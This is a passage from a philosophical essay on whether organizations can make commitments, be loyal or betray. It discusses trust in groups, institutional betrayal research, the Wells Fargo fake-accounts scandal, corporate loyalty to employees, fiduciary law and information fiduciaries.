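Kirby, Kirton and Crean (2018), in *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?*, describe a company's commitment as an obligation to someone in particular, who can hold the company to it by demanding compensation or at least an apology. A commitment overrides reasons that turn up later, such as the chance of a larger profit. A company can make one explicitly, through a promise or contract, or implicitly, by inviting people to rely on it. Their example of an implicit commitment is Facebook, which they think committed itself to protecting users' privacy by inviting them to store their data on its servers. They think it would have had this commitment even if its terms and conditions had stated that it would share the data with third parties.

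They also deny that feeling betrayed is proof of betrayal. If a company gave no sign that it would do what a customer was counting on, and nobody could have expected it to notice that she was counting on it, it had no commitment to her, even if she feels betrayed.

A commitment to do something is still not a commitment to be loyal. A drycleaner is committed to returning a shirt in one piece, but Cogley seems right that tearing it is no betrayal. The difference seems to be that in some dealings the customer gives the company a power over her that it could profit from using against her, on the understanding that it won't. Someone who asks a financial adviser where to put her savings expects a recommendation made for her sake. If he steers her into a poor fund because it pays him a commission, he has gone over to a rival in the sense that Fletcher required. A company that stores people's messages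 could sell them, and a care home could neglect residents who are unable to leave or complain. (Lawyers call some relationships of this kind fiduciary.)

A bank account is a less obvious case. The bank holds the customer's money and personal details, but she knows that it profits by lending at a higher rate than it pays her, so she can't call that disloyal. It owes her loyalty only within narrow limits. It must not secretly use its access to her money and her name for its own ends. Within those limits, its commitment seems as firm as the adviser's. Outside them, such as when it sets the price of a mortgage, she is an ordinary customer who can shop around.

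Advertising might widen the limits, since banks, for example, like to tell customers that they are on their side. Kirby and colleagues distinguish a commitment from a statement of an aspiration or aim, and most slogans are aspirations that no sensible customer takes for more. In 2017, Amazon, Nike and other companies signed a pledge to help cut American carbon emissions by 26 per cent by 2025, which Kirby and colleagues do count as an explicit commitment. They mention a Citigroup statement entitled "Our promise to our customers" alongside it. But a definite pledge need not be a pledge of loyalty. If Nike did nothing about its emissions, it would have broken its word, but it's hard to say whom it would have been disloyal to.

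A slogan matters more when it leads people to be less careful in dealings where the company already has power over them. Suppose a clerk tells an elderly customer that she needn't read a form because the bank looks after its own. The clerk has invited her to rely on the bank when it could most easily take advantage of her, so the slogan helps create a commitment that it could not create on a billboard.

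### Can anyone trust a group?

Betrayal is also a breach of trust, and some philosophers doubt that people trust organizations in the sense that betrayal requires. Katherine Hawley (2017), in *Trustworthy groups and organisations*, argued that the distinction between trusting and relying does not have the same significance for groups as for individuals. In earlier work she drew the distinction by what people feel when things go wrong. You may demand an apology from a friend who carelessly breaks your vase, but not from a shelf that collapses under it. Philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, call resentment, gratitude and similar feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that others show us.

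Hawley reinterpreted cases that look like trust in a group as trust in certain individuals combined with reliance on the group. Suppose an organization issues a false statement. The people who drafted it, checked it or supervised the checking had each undertaken to help make the organization's statements reliable, and we can blame whichever of them fell short. She compared the statement to a reading on a complex machine. We hold the designers, operators and maintainers responsible for its accuracy, although none of them asserts what the dial shows. She likewise treated anger at a group as anger at its members or at larger social structures. If she was right, customers who accuse the bank itself of betrayal are accusing the wrong target, and the argument from corporations fails at its first step.

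Paul Faulkner disagreed in 2018, arguing that citizens can trust a government in the moral sense and not merely rely on it. They expect it to make good decisions on their behalf and are optimistic that it will. He accepts that this ascribes some agency to the government, since we readily talk of governments cutting welfare or convicting offenders. Hawley could accept that way of talking but deny that we should take it at face value, so it doesn't settle the matter by itself.

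### What surveys can add

Pouryousefi and Tallant (2022), in *Empirical and Philosophical Reflections on Trust*, look for evidence in surveys conducted during and after the financial crisis. In 2008 the economists Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales asked a representative sample of 1,034 American households how much they trusted various people and institutions, on a scale from 1 ("I do not trust at all") to 5 ("I trust completely"). The average was 3.33 for people in general, 2.95 for banks and 2.60 for bankers. Pouryousefi and Tallant argue that if trusting a bank were just trusting its bankers, the last two figures should be about the same.

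They recognize that Hawley could reply that respondents said they trusted banks only in the loose sense in which people trust a shelf. This is a good reply, because an American in 2008 could think badly of bankers and still count on getting her deposit back, since the government insured it. The word "bankers" may also have made respondents think of the executives on the news rather than the clerk at their local branch. Either explanation would produce a gap of 0.35 without anyone trusting a bank in the moral sense.

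Pouryousefi and Tallant therefore look for anger, since Hawley had made feelings of this kind the mark of trust. This time the evidence comes from Britain, where Roger Bennett and Rita Kottasz asked 1,066 people whether they agreed with four statements about the banks' behaviour in the crisis, again on a scale from 1 to 5. Two statements denied any anger or irritation, so the researchers reversed those scores. The other two expressed violent anger. One was that thinking about the banks made the respondent feel like screaming at someone or banging on an object, and the other was that it made the respondent so mad they were about to blow up. The overall score was 3.67, where 3 is neutral. That is compatible with a good deal of irritation and not much rage. If everyone had given the two milder items the highest possible score, the average on the violent ones would have been only about 2.3.

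In a third study, Olivia Nicol interviewed 33 bankers about who was morally responsible for the crisis. They named "banks" more often than anything else, and could not say where inside the banks the responsibility lay. Pouryousefi and Tallant admit that one's natural response is to suspect that the bankers' answers were self-serving.

These findings show that people do get angry with banks as such, but not that they are right to. Hawley claimed that such anger is misdirected, or that we can explain it without supposing that groups are trustworthy or untrustworthy. Pouryousefi and Tallant give the example of a trickster who convinces a child that her blackboard is sending her messages. When the messages mislead her, she feels angry with the blackboard and betrayed by it. They rightly conclude that misplaced anger can accompany misplaced trust, but nobody would infer that a blackboard can betray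 a child. The surveys do put some pressure on Hawley, since anyone who thinks that so many people are confused should explain why. Pouryousefi and Tallant claim little more than this when they say that the data fit Faulkner's view better than Hawley's.

In a later paper, *On the possibility of a normative account of corporate trust*, Pouryousefi and Tallant (2025) ask whether the firm, its members, both or neither betray us when a company such as Volkswagen cheats on emissions tests. They hold that we can trust a firm only if we can properly blame the firm itself, and that blaming its chief executive or its experts is no substitute. They compare a firm to a class of children who all talk moderately loudly and so disturb an examination next door. They say it would be inappropriate to blame one child or a few, because the class as a whole made the noise. But a noisy class resembles List's strikers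 more than it resembles a firm with a board and procedures. We can blame each child a little for being a little too loud, without supposing that the class is an agent. Pouryousefi and Tallant take no position on whether corporate agents exist. They argue only that people who think we can trust firms should also believe in corporate agents.

### Trust without anger

Matthew Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023) defends group trust without relying on anger. Bennett grants that Hawley's doubts about anger have merit. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which eleven workers died, many people were furious with BP. But reactive attitudes such as anger respond to how others regard us, and BP's negligence might have come from incompetence, internal dysfunction or cutting corners for profit, none of which is a personal slight. He also questions whether a corporation can feel the pain it has caused.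 He doesn't think these arguments are conclusive, but he thinks they leave the burden of proof on those who would base group trust on anger.

He then points out that we distinguish trusting a group from relying on it even when nobody is angry. A corrupt politician may rely on the courts to be too incompetent to catch him without trusting them. Someone who disapproves of profit-driven drug companies may rely on them to develop a vaccine quickly, because there is money in it, and still not trust them. Neither person has confidence in the group's commitments. Relying on a group only requires expecting it to act favourably, whatever its reasons, while trusting it requires expecting it to do so because of its commitments.

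On this account, a group can be a proper object of trust if it can make commitments, keep them and respond to reasons that others give it. Bennett argues that many groups meet these conditions. A company makes commitments when it signs contracts, and when it chooses to run a factory that is subject to pollution rules. A trade union responds to reasons when its members argue that it is neglecting something it stands for and it changes what it does. These conditions are close to those in the third step of the argument from corporations, and Bennett reaches them without assuming that groups have minds.

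Hawley would say that the confidence really concerns the members. Bennett replies that confidence in an institution can differ from confidence in its members. A person can remain confident in an institution through a complete change of staff, or without knowing anything about who runs it. She can also think well of everyone who works there and expect the bureaucracy to defeat them. Bennett also rejects the comparison with a machine. If residents suspect a factory of polluting the local water, they can test what it discharges and learn something the company didn't mean to tell them. If they trust the company's public statements instead, they risk being deliberately misled, which a dial can't do even when it is wrong.

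This shows that people can trust an organization, but it does not yet show that an organization can betray them. Bennett himself says that a colleague who is less devoted to the work than you had hoped has let you down but not betrayed you, because you could not have demanded that devotion. Betrayal requires a commitment that the other party can insist on, and on Stout's definition it must be a commitment to loyalty. A company that breaks pollution rules has breached a commitment, but not a commitment to be loyal to anyone.

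Where a company does have a commitment to loyalty, however, Bennett's account fits well with Stout's, because Stout's definition does not mention what the victim feels and so is compatible with Bennett's concession about anger. That concession is a bigger problem for Cogley's account, which starts from the feeling of betrayal. If nobody could fittingly resent an organization, it would be hard to see how anyone could fittingly feel betrayed by one.

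### Institutional betrayal

Psychologists use the word "betrayal" more broadly. In *Institutional Betrayal*, Smith and Freyd apply the title phrase to any case in which an institution harms someone who trusts or depends on it, including by failing to act. Dependence without trust is enough, so the courts can betray a woman who expects them to ignore her reports of domestic violence but may need them to get a divorce.

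Smith and Freyd's definition of betrayal is much wider than Stout's, because it requires no commitment. Kirby and colleagues describe cocoa farmers in Ghana whose living depends on a price that Hershey's, Nestlé and consumers in richer countries strongly influence. A chocolate company that drove down the price would harm people who depend on that price, which would seem to meet Smith and Freyd's definition. But unless the company had undertaken to look after the farmers, it would have exploited them without being disloyal. Smith and Freyd mostly discuss cases closer to Stout's, involving schools, churches, sports teams and armed forces, which demand loyalty from members and often take charge of their welfare. In one borderline example, a student at a college next to the University of Notre Dame reported to Notre Dame's campus police that one of the university's football players had assaulted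 her, and the police did not interview him for two weeks. After her death her father spoke of "a sense of betrayal". She was not a member of the university, but her family revered it and she had to depend on its police.

Smith and Freyd (2013), in *Dangerous Safe Havens*, measured the phenomenon with an online survey of students at one American university, who had signed up without knowing the subject. They analysed the answers of the 345 women, 233 of whom reported at least one unwanted sexual experience. The researchers asked whether an institution had played a role in the experience in any of seven ways, including creating an environment in which such experiences seemed like no big deal, making them difficult to report, covering them up and punishing the woman. Of the 233, 46 per cent reported at least one of the seven. The most common was the environment in which the experience seemed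 like no big deal (50 women), and the least common was punishment (5 women). Most of the institutions were universities or parts of them, such as halls of residence.

The women also completed a checklist of 40 symptoms. Smith and Freyd found that the number of institutional failures women reported did not by itself predict symptoms after accounting for the number of unwanted experiences. They then tested whether the link between unwanted experiences and symptoms was stronger among women who reported more institutional failures. They report that it was for four groups of symptoms: anxiety, dissociation, sexual problems and symptoms typical of sexual trauma. However, their results table marks the effect as statistically significant only for anxiety and the symptoms typical of sexual trauma. The survey also relied on women's memories and was conducted only once, so it cannot establish that the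 institutions' conduct made the symptoms worse. Women who were suffering more may have been more likely to notice how an institution had failed them.

The wording of the questionnaire matters more than the size of the effect in deciding whether an organization can betray people. The women were asked what an institution had done or failed to do, not how far they felt betrayed. Smith and Freyd applied the term "betrayal" afterwards, on the theory that harm within a relationship of trust or dependence is especially damaging. They also told the women that the institution they had in mind "may or may not call to mind specific individuals", so the answers don't show whether a woman blamed a university or a particular dean.

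Robert D. Smith (2021), in *Toward a Theory of Institutions*, thinks the first question to ask is "who or what is the institution". He examines two disputes at Johns Hopkins University. The university said it needed its own police force because the Baltimore police were not accountable, and then ignored the explicit disapproval of its staff and students. When it cut funding for teaching fellowships in women, gender and sexuality, it answered objectors in market terms. Smith argues that the university kept changing its view of whom it was accountable to, and warns against treating an institution as monolithic.

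In *Telling on Themselves*, a former teacher's account of her dismissal by a Christian college, Vanden Bout shows that who counts as harming the college depends on what the college is. If it is the people whose daily work carries out its mission, then a president who dismisses the cleaners a week before Christmas to save money is harming it, but if it is a few people in power, then a teacher who organizes a collection for the cleaners is a threat to it. List and Pettit would say that the college is neither, since a group agent is its members organized by its procedures for making up its mind. This answers Smith's question in principle, but in a particular case one still has to find out which procedures the organization really followed, as opposed to those in its handbook.

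### The accounts nobody asked for

The American bank Wells Fargo set its branch employees demanding targets for selling more products to existing customers. Many employees met them by opening deposit accounts and applying for credit cards in customers' names without their permission. Some customers paid fees on accounts they didn't know they had. By the time the practice became a national scandal in 2016, the bank had dismissed thousands of employees over it.

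The commitment is easier to establish. If the staff had talked customers into accounts they didn't need, that would have been an ordinary commercial wrong. Instead, employees used names and personal details that customers had entrusted to the bank, without the customers' knowledge, to improve sales figures. A bank owes its customers loyalty only within narrow limits, but the duty covers how it uses their information. On Fletcher's view of loyalty, the bank's own profit also counts as a rival to the customer.

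The customers were also relying on the bank, since few people check whether they hold accounts they never opened. Kirby and colleagues have a stricter standard for reliance than Stout. They hold that someone who makes contingency plans against a breach is no longer relying, so a suspicious customer who checked every statement might not count. For Stout, she would still be relying on the bank by leaving her details with it, just as the climber relied on a distrusted partner by grabbing their hand. Stout's standard suits banking better, because most people have to bank somewhere.

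The remaining item on the checklist is whether the failure was the party's own act, and here there are three readings.

**Many employees betrayed customers.** Hawley's approach suggests this reading, and so do the dismissals. Whoever filled in a false application deceived a customer, and had a job that included looking after her affairs. This could be betrayal even without ill will. On Stout's definition, fear doesn't excuse a getaway driver who talks to the police, and an employee afraid of losing his job is in a similar position. But many customers had never met the employee concerned and had entrusted nothing to him personally. Their agreement was with the bank. This reading also makes it a coincidence that so many people in so many branches did the same thing. Smith and Freyd observe that an institution facing accusations may single out the wrongdoers as unrepresentative, which obscures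 the policies that helped them.

**Managers betrayed customers.** Kirby and colleagues describe two ways managers can be behind a breach. At Ford, the president and board knew that the Pinto's fuel tank often ruptured in rear-end collisions. They commissioned a cost-benefit analysis and decided that the sales were worth more than the lawsuits they foresaw. In the LIBOR scandal, employees at several banks who reported interbank interest rates colluded with traders to report false ones. No senior manager decided on this, but managers had designed the internal checks that made it possible. Wells Fargo looks more like LIBOR, except that its targets also gave employees a reason to cheat. A manager who knew what the targets were causing and kept them anyway deserves much of the blame. But one manager may have set the targets without seeing the complaints, while another handled complaints and had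 no say over targets.

**The bank betrayed customers.** It made the commitment in a contract under its own name, and it also set the sales targets. On List's account of agency, a group's goals are the ones that explain what it does, and the targets were a better guide to what happened in the branches than the rules were. This suggests an answer to the objection that employees acted against the bank's wishes because its rules forbade opening accounts without consent. But this reasoning shows only that the bank's goal was to sell accounts. If the bank failed to foresee how employees would respond, it was careless and let its customers down without betraying them.

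Whether the bank betrayed its customers therefore depends on what it did once it knew. Suppose that reports of the practice came in through its own channels, and that it went on dismissing the culprits while keeping the targets. It would then have known that its way of selling was being turned against the people whose details it held, which was a reason to stop, and would have given more weight to its sales. That is disloyalty in the same sense as the financial adviser's. No single manager had to make the whole choice, just as none of the three directors had to decide to break the firm's promise. If the reports never reached anyone who could connect them with the targets, the charge against the bank is weaker, and it is better described as a badly run bank with many dishonest employees.

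The readings don't exclude one another, since an employee can betray a customer while carrying out the bank's betrayal of her. Hawley might then ask what the third reading adds. Bennett's point about changes of staff gives one answer. Suppose a customer discovers a false account after every employee and manager involved has left. She can still demand an explanation and an apology from the bank, although nobody who now works there has wronged her. Hawley could reply that the bank owes her a refund only in the way the owner of a faulty machine would. But a machine's owner is someone other than the machine, and it is hard to say who the bank's owner would be in this sense. The shareholders may have bought their shares last week, and they never promised her anything.

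## Whether an organization can be loyal to its members

Anyone who says that Wells Fargo betrayed its customers assumes that the bank could have been loyal to them and wasn't. If organizations cannot be loyal, they cannot seriously commit themselves to loyalty, and so on Stout's definition they cannot betray anyone. Philosophers of business have mostly asked whether employees owe loyalty to their companies. One well-known answer is that they can't, because a company cannot be loyal in return.

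### Duska's argument

Ronald Duska, a business ethicist, gave that answer in 1985. According to a research guide by EBSCO, a publisher of research databases, he held that nobody can be loyal or disloyal to a company, because employers do not reciprocate and care only about profit. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, reduces the argument to two premises:

1. Loyalty is appropriate only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward.
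2. The relationship between an employee and a company does not demand such sacrifice.

It follows that companies are not proper objects of loyalty. Corvino replies that the phrase about self-sacrifice can be read narrowly, which makes the first premise false, or broadly, which makes the second false. Friendship shows why it is hard to find a reading that makes both true. Friends who lend each other money usually expect something back, if only that the other would do the same. A reading strict enough to exclude that expectation would rule out loyalty between most friends, while a reading loose enough to include friendship would also include many jobs. Oxley and Wittkower (2011), in *Care and Loyalty in the Workplace*, quote Corvino as saying that business requires "a certain degree of self-sacrifice in the service of a collective goal".

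In *Employee Loyalty*, Hajdin (2005) treats Corvino's version of Duska's argument as one of four possible reconstructions and finds that all four fail. The other three rest on different facts about employment: that employers don't reciprocate employees' loyalty, that employment is a commercial relationship, and that it is an instrumental one, in which each side uses the other to get something else.

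The last two facts are weak grounds for Duska's conclusion. A lawyer charges fees and can still be loyal to her client. People also join associations for what they can get out of them and later come to value them for their own sake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Oxley and Wittkower argue that a company differs from a bank account, to which it would be very strange to feel loyal, because even a company that puts profit first has products, a public reputation and other aims that an employee could come to care about.

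The point about reciprocity is harder to dismiss. Zimmerman (2015), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes the management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer as saying that companies violate their implicit contracts with employees daily. One-sided loyalty can also harm the person who has it. Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Managers exploit loyal workers over less committed colleagues* describes a study in which managers chose loyal workers to exploit because they thought loyalty included a duty to make sacrifices for the company. Workers who put up with this gained a reputation for loyalty, which made managers more likely to pick them again. But a company can break an implicit contract only if it has one, and Pfeffer's complaint that companies fail to repay loyalty would make little sense if they were incapable of repaying it.

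Hajdin puts the burden of proof on those who say employees should be loyal. He argues separately that employees' loyalty should be limited, because companies with publicly traded shares can change so radically that there may be little left of what an employee was loyal to.

Duska's argument also applies to whistleblowing, since an employee who has no loyalty to the company cannot be disloyal by reporting its wrongdoing. Larmer (1992), in *Whistleblowing and employee loyalty*, reaches a similar result while accepting that employees owe loyalty, because he holds that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with it. Ewin (1993), in *Corporate Loyalty*, suggests how the two could be compatible. He describes a Procter & Gamble executive who insisted that the company made the best toilet paper on the market. The executive was loyal to a company with certain standards. Someone with that sort of loyalty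 wants the company to expose and correct its mistakes, and might blow the whistle on managers who hide them.

If an employee can be loyal to a company by exposing its managers, then loyalty to the company is not just loyalty to the people who run it. Conversely, when a company stands by its workers, the loyalty might be the company's or only that of someone in charge.

### Whose sacrifice?

The argument from corporations depends on the claim behind Duska's complaint about reciprocity, that a company cannot make a sacrifice for anyone, and not on whether employees ought to be loyal. Ewin gives the best argument for this claim, although his subject is what kind of loyalty managers should seek from employees. He says that we don't recognize someone as loyal if they will never sacrifice anything for the object of their loyalty, and that "corporations cannot be generous". Managers act for the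 shareholders, so if they give money away, or pay more tax than the law requires, they are giving away what belongs to others, which he calls theft. Apparent generosity is acceptable if it is public relations that raises profits in the long run, but then it isn't generosity.

Together these two claims seem to imply that companies cannot be loyal. Ewin doesn't say so, and one of his examples suggests otherwise. He imagines an employee of twenty years who takes her firm's secrets to a competitor after it "saw her through hard times". He calls her disloyal as well as dishonest, whereas someone who did the same after one day would only be dishonest. Part of the reason for the difference is the firm's past conduct, which looks a good deal like loyalty.

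The argument from shareholders' money has at least two gaps. First, many organizations have no shareholders. Ewin himself counts universities and charities among corporations, and a university that keeps its lecturers on through a lean year is not spending anyone's dividends. Second, a company can lose things its shareholders never had. If it turns down a merger to protect its staff, it may lose its place in the market or fail in a plan it has pursued for a decade. A shareholder who sold in time would lose nothing, but the company would still have given up one of its goals.

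Ewin's treatment of honesty suggests a third reply. He thinks companies can be honest or dishonest but not generous. Shareholders can donate their dividends to charity, but they cannot be honest on the company's behalf, because its honesty shows only in how it presents itself. Keeping a commitment works the same way. If a company promises its workers secure jobs and then dismisses them, shareholders who send the workers money are kind, but the promise remains broken because only the company can keep it. So even someone who accepts Ewin's view of shareholders can allow a company to be loyal in one way, by committing itself to people and keeping that commitment even to its own disadvantage.

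Oxley and Wittkower would not call that loyalty. They think loyalty expresses care, goes beyond what a contract requires, and cannot be an obligation. Their example of a loyal employer is a manager who has to dismiss a long-serving employee because of budget cuts and then helps her find another job or lends her money. This is admirable, but the loyalty is the manager's. The company, as they describe it, has just let the employee go, and they regard it as only an abstract legal entity apart from the people who represent it. Their standard also seems too demanding for promises of support. When keeping such a promise becomes expensive, a company can often avoid doing so, for example by paying compensation or reading the terms narrowly. A company that doesn't try to avoid it does more than a court could make it do.

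### The mill and the welding company

Two American manufacturers show how hard it is to find a case in which both the sacrifice and the company's responsibility for it are clear.

On 11 December 1995 a fire destroyed much of Malden Mills, a Massachusetts textile company that made Polartec fleece and employed about 3,000 people. Within days the owner, Aaron Feuerstein, announced that he would keep paying idle workers for a month, and he then extended the pay twice. He also rebuilt in Massachusetts while many textile companies were moving to places with cheaper labor. The company took on heavy debts and filed for bankruptcy protection in 2001, and Feuerstein lost control of it. Later owners moved the work elsewhere, much of it to Tennessee.

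Someone was loyal here on any account of loyalty. The wages were a cost, which is enough for Kleinig, and cheaper workers elsewhere were the kind of rival Fletcher requires. But the decision was Feuerstein's. He could disregard Ewin's warning about shareholders because the money at risk was largely his own, and he attributed his decision to his religious convictions. "Malden Mills was loyal to its workers" may therefore be shorthand for saying that its owner was, much as "the firm thinks" is shorthand for what a dictator thinks when one runs the firm. Events under later owners fit this reading but don't prove it, since those owners had bought the company out of bankruptcy and had made the workers no such promises.

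Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio, made guaranteed employment a formal policy in 1958. It promised American employees with enough years of service at least 30 hours of work a week. In return, they had to accept job transfers and shorter hours when business was slow. James Lincoln, who had led the company for decades, died in 1965, and his successors kept the guarantee. In the recession of the early 1980s they cut hours instead of jobs and sent some factory workers out to sell welding machines. A decade later, the company lost heavily on foreign acquisitions. It closed plants abroad, where the guarantee did not apply, but borrowed money to pay its American workers their annual bonus.

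Keeping this promise is much more plausibly the company's own conduct. People who had not made the promise kept it, and a manager who would have preferred to dismiss workers had to take into account a policy he hadn't chosen. The policy explains why Lincoln Electric behaved alike under several chief executives better than their individual characters do. It was also partial, as loyalty is, since it protected workers in Ohio but not in Germany.

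It is less clear that Lincoln Electric sacrificed anything. The company paid many of its factory workers by the piece, and such workers have little reason to work faster if they expect to finish the available work and lose their jobs. A job guarantee removes that fear and spares the company the cost of hiring and training new staff when business recovers. Even borrowing to pay the bonus may have been prudent if managers feared that the incentive system would collapse without it.

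### Loyalty and a policy that pays

The guarantee could still be an act of loyalty even though it benefited the company, just as an employee who earns a promotion through loyalty can still be loyal. *Clearing Up the Egoist Difficulty with Loyalty* (2006) disputes the common view that loyalty requires sacrificing one's own interests, and argues that a company and an employee can be loyal to values they share. Elegido (2013), in *Does It Make Sense to Be a Loyal Employee?*, says one benefit of loyalty is that it makes employees more trustworthy and so more valuable.

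Benefiting from loyalty is different from being ready to abandon people once the benefit ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related point about friendship by the philosopher Peter Railton. People may do the most good overall if they favour their friends without calculating the good each time, since calculating would undermine the friendship. A company could likewise adopt a job guarantee because it expects the guarantee to pay over thirty years, and then refuse to reconsider it in bad quarters. It would be loyal in those quarters even though it became loyal out of self-interest. A company that recalculated each year and kept finding that the guarantee still paid would behave the same way until the first year it found that the guarantee no longer did.

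We would therefore need to know what Lincoln Electric would have done if its directors had become convinced that the guarantee would lose money permanently. Its record suggests an answer but doesn't settle the question, because the guarantee had hardly ever been so clearly a bad bargain. The best evidence would be a case where the board accepted a forecast of lasting losses and still kept the policy because the company had given its word.

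Even that decision might not reveal a motive of the company's own. Suppose all three directors vote to keep a guarantee. One thinks that promises should be kept, another thinks that the policy keeps productivity high, and the third is afraid of a strike. If the board voted on each reason separately, each would lose two to one. The company would have acted as a loyal company would, but without having accepted any reason for doing so.

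This is the discursive dilemma again, applied to motives, and the board can again avoid it by settling the premises first, here by recording that the promise binds the company. If the company then acts on the recorded reason when doing so is expensive, and can cite it when someone challenges a dismissal, the promise is the company's reason in much the same sense that the decision is the company's decision. (Minutes can be window dressing, so what the company does later matters more than what it wrote down.)

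### Loyalty as a legal duty

In trust law, courts have long held organizations to a duty of loyalty, even though philosophers disagree about corporate motives. A trustee, often a bank or trust company, holds property for the benefit of other people, its beneficiaries, and owes them undivided loyalty. Under the two main rules of this duty, the trustee must not put itself where its own interests, or those of another client, conflict with its duty to the beneficiaries, and it must not make an unauthorized profit from its position. Other fiduciaries, such as company directors and agents, owe similar duties.

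Suppose a trust company manages an inheritance that includes a house, and sells the house to one of its own subsidiaries at market price. Under the traditional American rule, the beneficiaries can have the sale set aside without showing that the price was unfair or that anyone acted in bad faith. The trust company has a defence if the terms of the trust permitted the sale, a court approved it, or the beneficiaries gave informed consent.

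The rule can be hard on honest people. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor acting for a family trust thought that a company in which it held shares was badly run. The trust was in no position to buy control. He and one of the beneficiaries bought the remaining shares with their own money, relying partly on information they had obtained while representing the trust, and reorganized the company. Both they and the trust made a good profit. By three to two, the House of Lords made them hand over their profit, less an allowance for their work, although nobody doubted their honesty.

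Under the rules on conflicts, an organization can have a conflict of interest that none of its employees has. One department of a bank may be lending to a company while another manages trusts that own its shares. The loan officer wants the loan repaid, and the trust officer wants to sell the shares before bad news gets out. Neither has divided loyalties, because each has one job. The conflict is the bank's, which is why banks build internal barriers to stop information from passing between such departments. If the bank lets the lending department delay a sale of the trust's shares, it has favored itself over the beneficiaries, even though the trust officer may only have followed an instruction he did not understand.

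This supports the view that an organization can fail in loyalty as a whole, but a legal ruling doesn't establish it. Courts attach duties and liabilities to many things for convenience. In maritime law, for example, a claimant can sue a ship, but nobody infers from this that the ship is an agent.

The law of trusts also shows that people can set a standard of loyalty, apply it to an organization and enforce it by looking at conduct alone, without finding out what anyone felt or wanted. Courts have good reason to do this. A trustee's motives are hard to prove, the beneficiaries often know little about what the trustee does, and a trustee with a conflict of interest may deceive itself about its own motives. People who judge AI systems by their behaviour because they cannot read the systems' motives are in a similar position.

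But a fiduciary can breach the duty without being disloyal in the ordinary sense. The solicitor in *Boardman v Phipps* broke a rule designed to keep fiduciaries away from temptation, and it would be unkind and probably false to say he betrayed the family. Keeping the duty isn't enough for loyalty either. Oxley and Wittkower say that fiduciary duties may require actions that look loyal from outside, and Keller locates loyalty largely in a person's feelings and motives. A trust company that obeys every rule only because it fears lawsuits gives its beneficiaries what they are owed, but it will stop if the threat of lawsuits goes away.

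English judges have distinguished disloyalty from other failures. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), Lord Justice Millett held that someone who loyally does his incompetent best is not unfaithful. An adviser who misreads a document may owe damages for carelessness, but he hasn't breached a fiduciary duty. Stout's distinction between letting someone down and betraying them is similar.

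Conduct can be evidence of loyalty, but one transaction is poor evidence, since Kleinig's test is whether someone stays when staying is to their disadvantage. Lincoln Electric's record through several downturns is better evidence of whether it is loyal than a single lawful sale is of whether a trust company is. An organization can have such a record whether or not it feels anything.

### Serving two masters

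Most large companies owe duties to more than one group, and critics doubt that a company can be loyal to outsiders while it must also serve its shareholders. American lawyers have debated this question in relation to online companies. In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries". Doctors and lawyers learn a lot about their clients, who cannot easily check how that information is used, so the law forbids using it against them. Balkin thought that online companies were in a similar position and should have similar but narrower duties. They could still make money from advertising, but they could not invite people's trust and then use their data against them. As an example of what these duties would forbid, he and Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described a map service that presents a route as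 the best one because a restaurant chain has paid to have drivers sent past its door.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, replied in 2019 that the proposal ignored the duties such companies already had. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company makes its money by holding people's attention and selling advertisers access to them, what benefits shareholders will often be bad for users, whereas a doctor's fees do not usually depend on keeping patients ill. Khan and Pozen thought that such a company could hardly be loyal to its users without giving up that business, and that calling it a fiduciary might weaken support for stronger remedies, such as breaking it up.

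Balkin answered that directors' duties to shareholders never required them to break the law, so a legal duty to users would only limit how the company could seek profit. The example of trust companies supports his answer. They also have shareholders, but nobody thinks this excuses a trust company for taking a beneficiary's inheritance. The law puts loyalty to beneficiaries first when the two loyalties conflict, and the directors serve shareholders by earning fees for work done in the beneficiaries' interest.

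Khan and Pozen's objection is stronger when applied to particular businesses than to companies in general. A trust company can prosper while serving its beneficiaries well, because they pay it to do so. An online company that depends on advertising might have to act against its users' interests to keep its revenue growing, and a duty of loyalty narrow enough to be compatible with that business might forbid only the most blatant abuses.

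An organization caught between two groups might also deny being disloyal. The Stanford Encyclopedia holds that a person who lets down a friend to look after his dying mother has not been disloyal to the friend, although he may owe an apology. A factory owner who has to choose between his workers' jobs and his customers' safety could claim the same excuse. The excuse is much less convincing from a company that invited people to rely on it while it was being paid to work against them. Nobody forced that conflict on the company, and the rules for trustees require a fiduciary to avoid such conflicts.

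## Whether betrayal needs a mind that can feel

A court can hold a trust company to its duty of loyalty without asking what anyone there feels. But betrayal is a moral charge, and some people think that only something with feelings can deserve it. On their view, a bank may break a commitment to its customers and owe them compensation, but it cannot betray them, because it cannot feel shame.

### Two ways to lack a unified mind

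Someone who denies that a bank has a unified mind may mean that it lacks a unified consciousness, with a single point of view, or that it lacks rational unity. Something has rational unity if one reasonably consistent set of beliefs and goals guides what it does. Thomas Nagel's test for consciousness is whether there is something it is like to be the thing in question. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness.

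A man who resolves every morning to save money and spends it every evening has little rational unity about money, but he feels both the resolve and the regret from one point of view. However, if the three directors of the firm with the faulty product vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, the firm has one consistent view on whether to warn its customers, while each director has separate feelings about it.

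On List and Pettit's account, a group agent needs a good deal of rational unity, because its beliefs and goals couldn't explain what it does if they constantly contradicted one another. The unity doesn't have to be perfect, since individual people also live with inconsistencies like the conflict between Wells Fargo's rules and its sales targets. But List and Pettit do not think group agents are conscious, and most philosophers agree.

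Betrayal requires some rational unity, because the party that breaks the commitment has to be the one that made it. Whether it also requires consciousness depends partly on what it takes to be responsible for anything.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. He assumes that each is necessary and that together they are enough:

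- **Moral agency.** The entity is an intentional agent that can also judge what is right or wrong and let those judgements guide its choices. Many animals pursue goals but cannot do this, which is why we don't hold them responsible.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or at least reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It can choose between alternatives, and its own intentions make the difference to what it does. A person's reflexes and spasms fail this condition.

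None of the conditions mentions feelings. Pettit's main example of a case in which they matter is a shipwreck.

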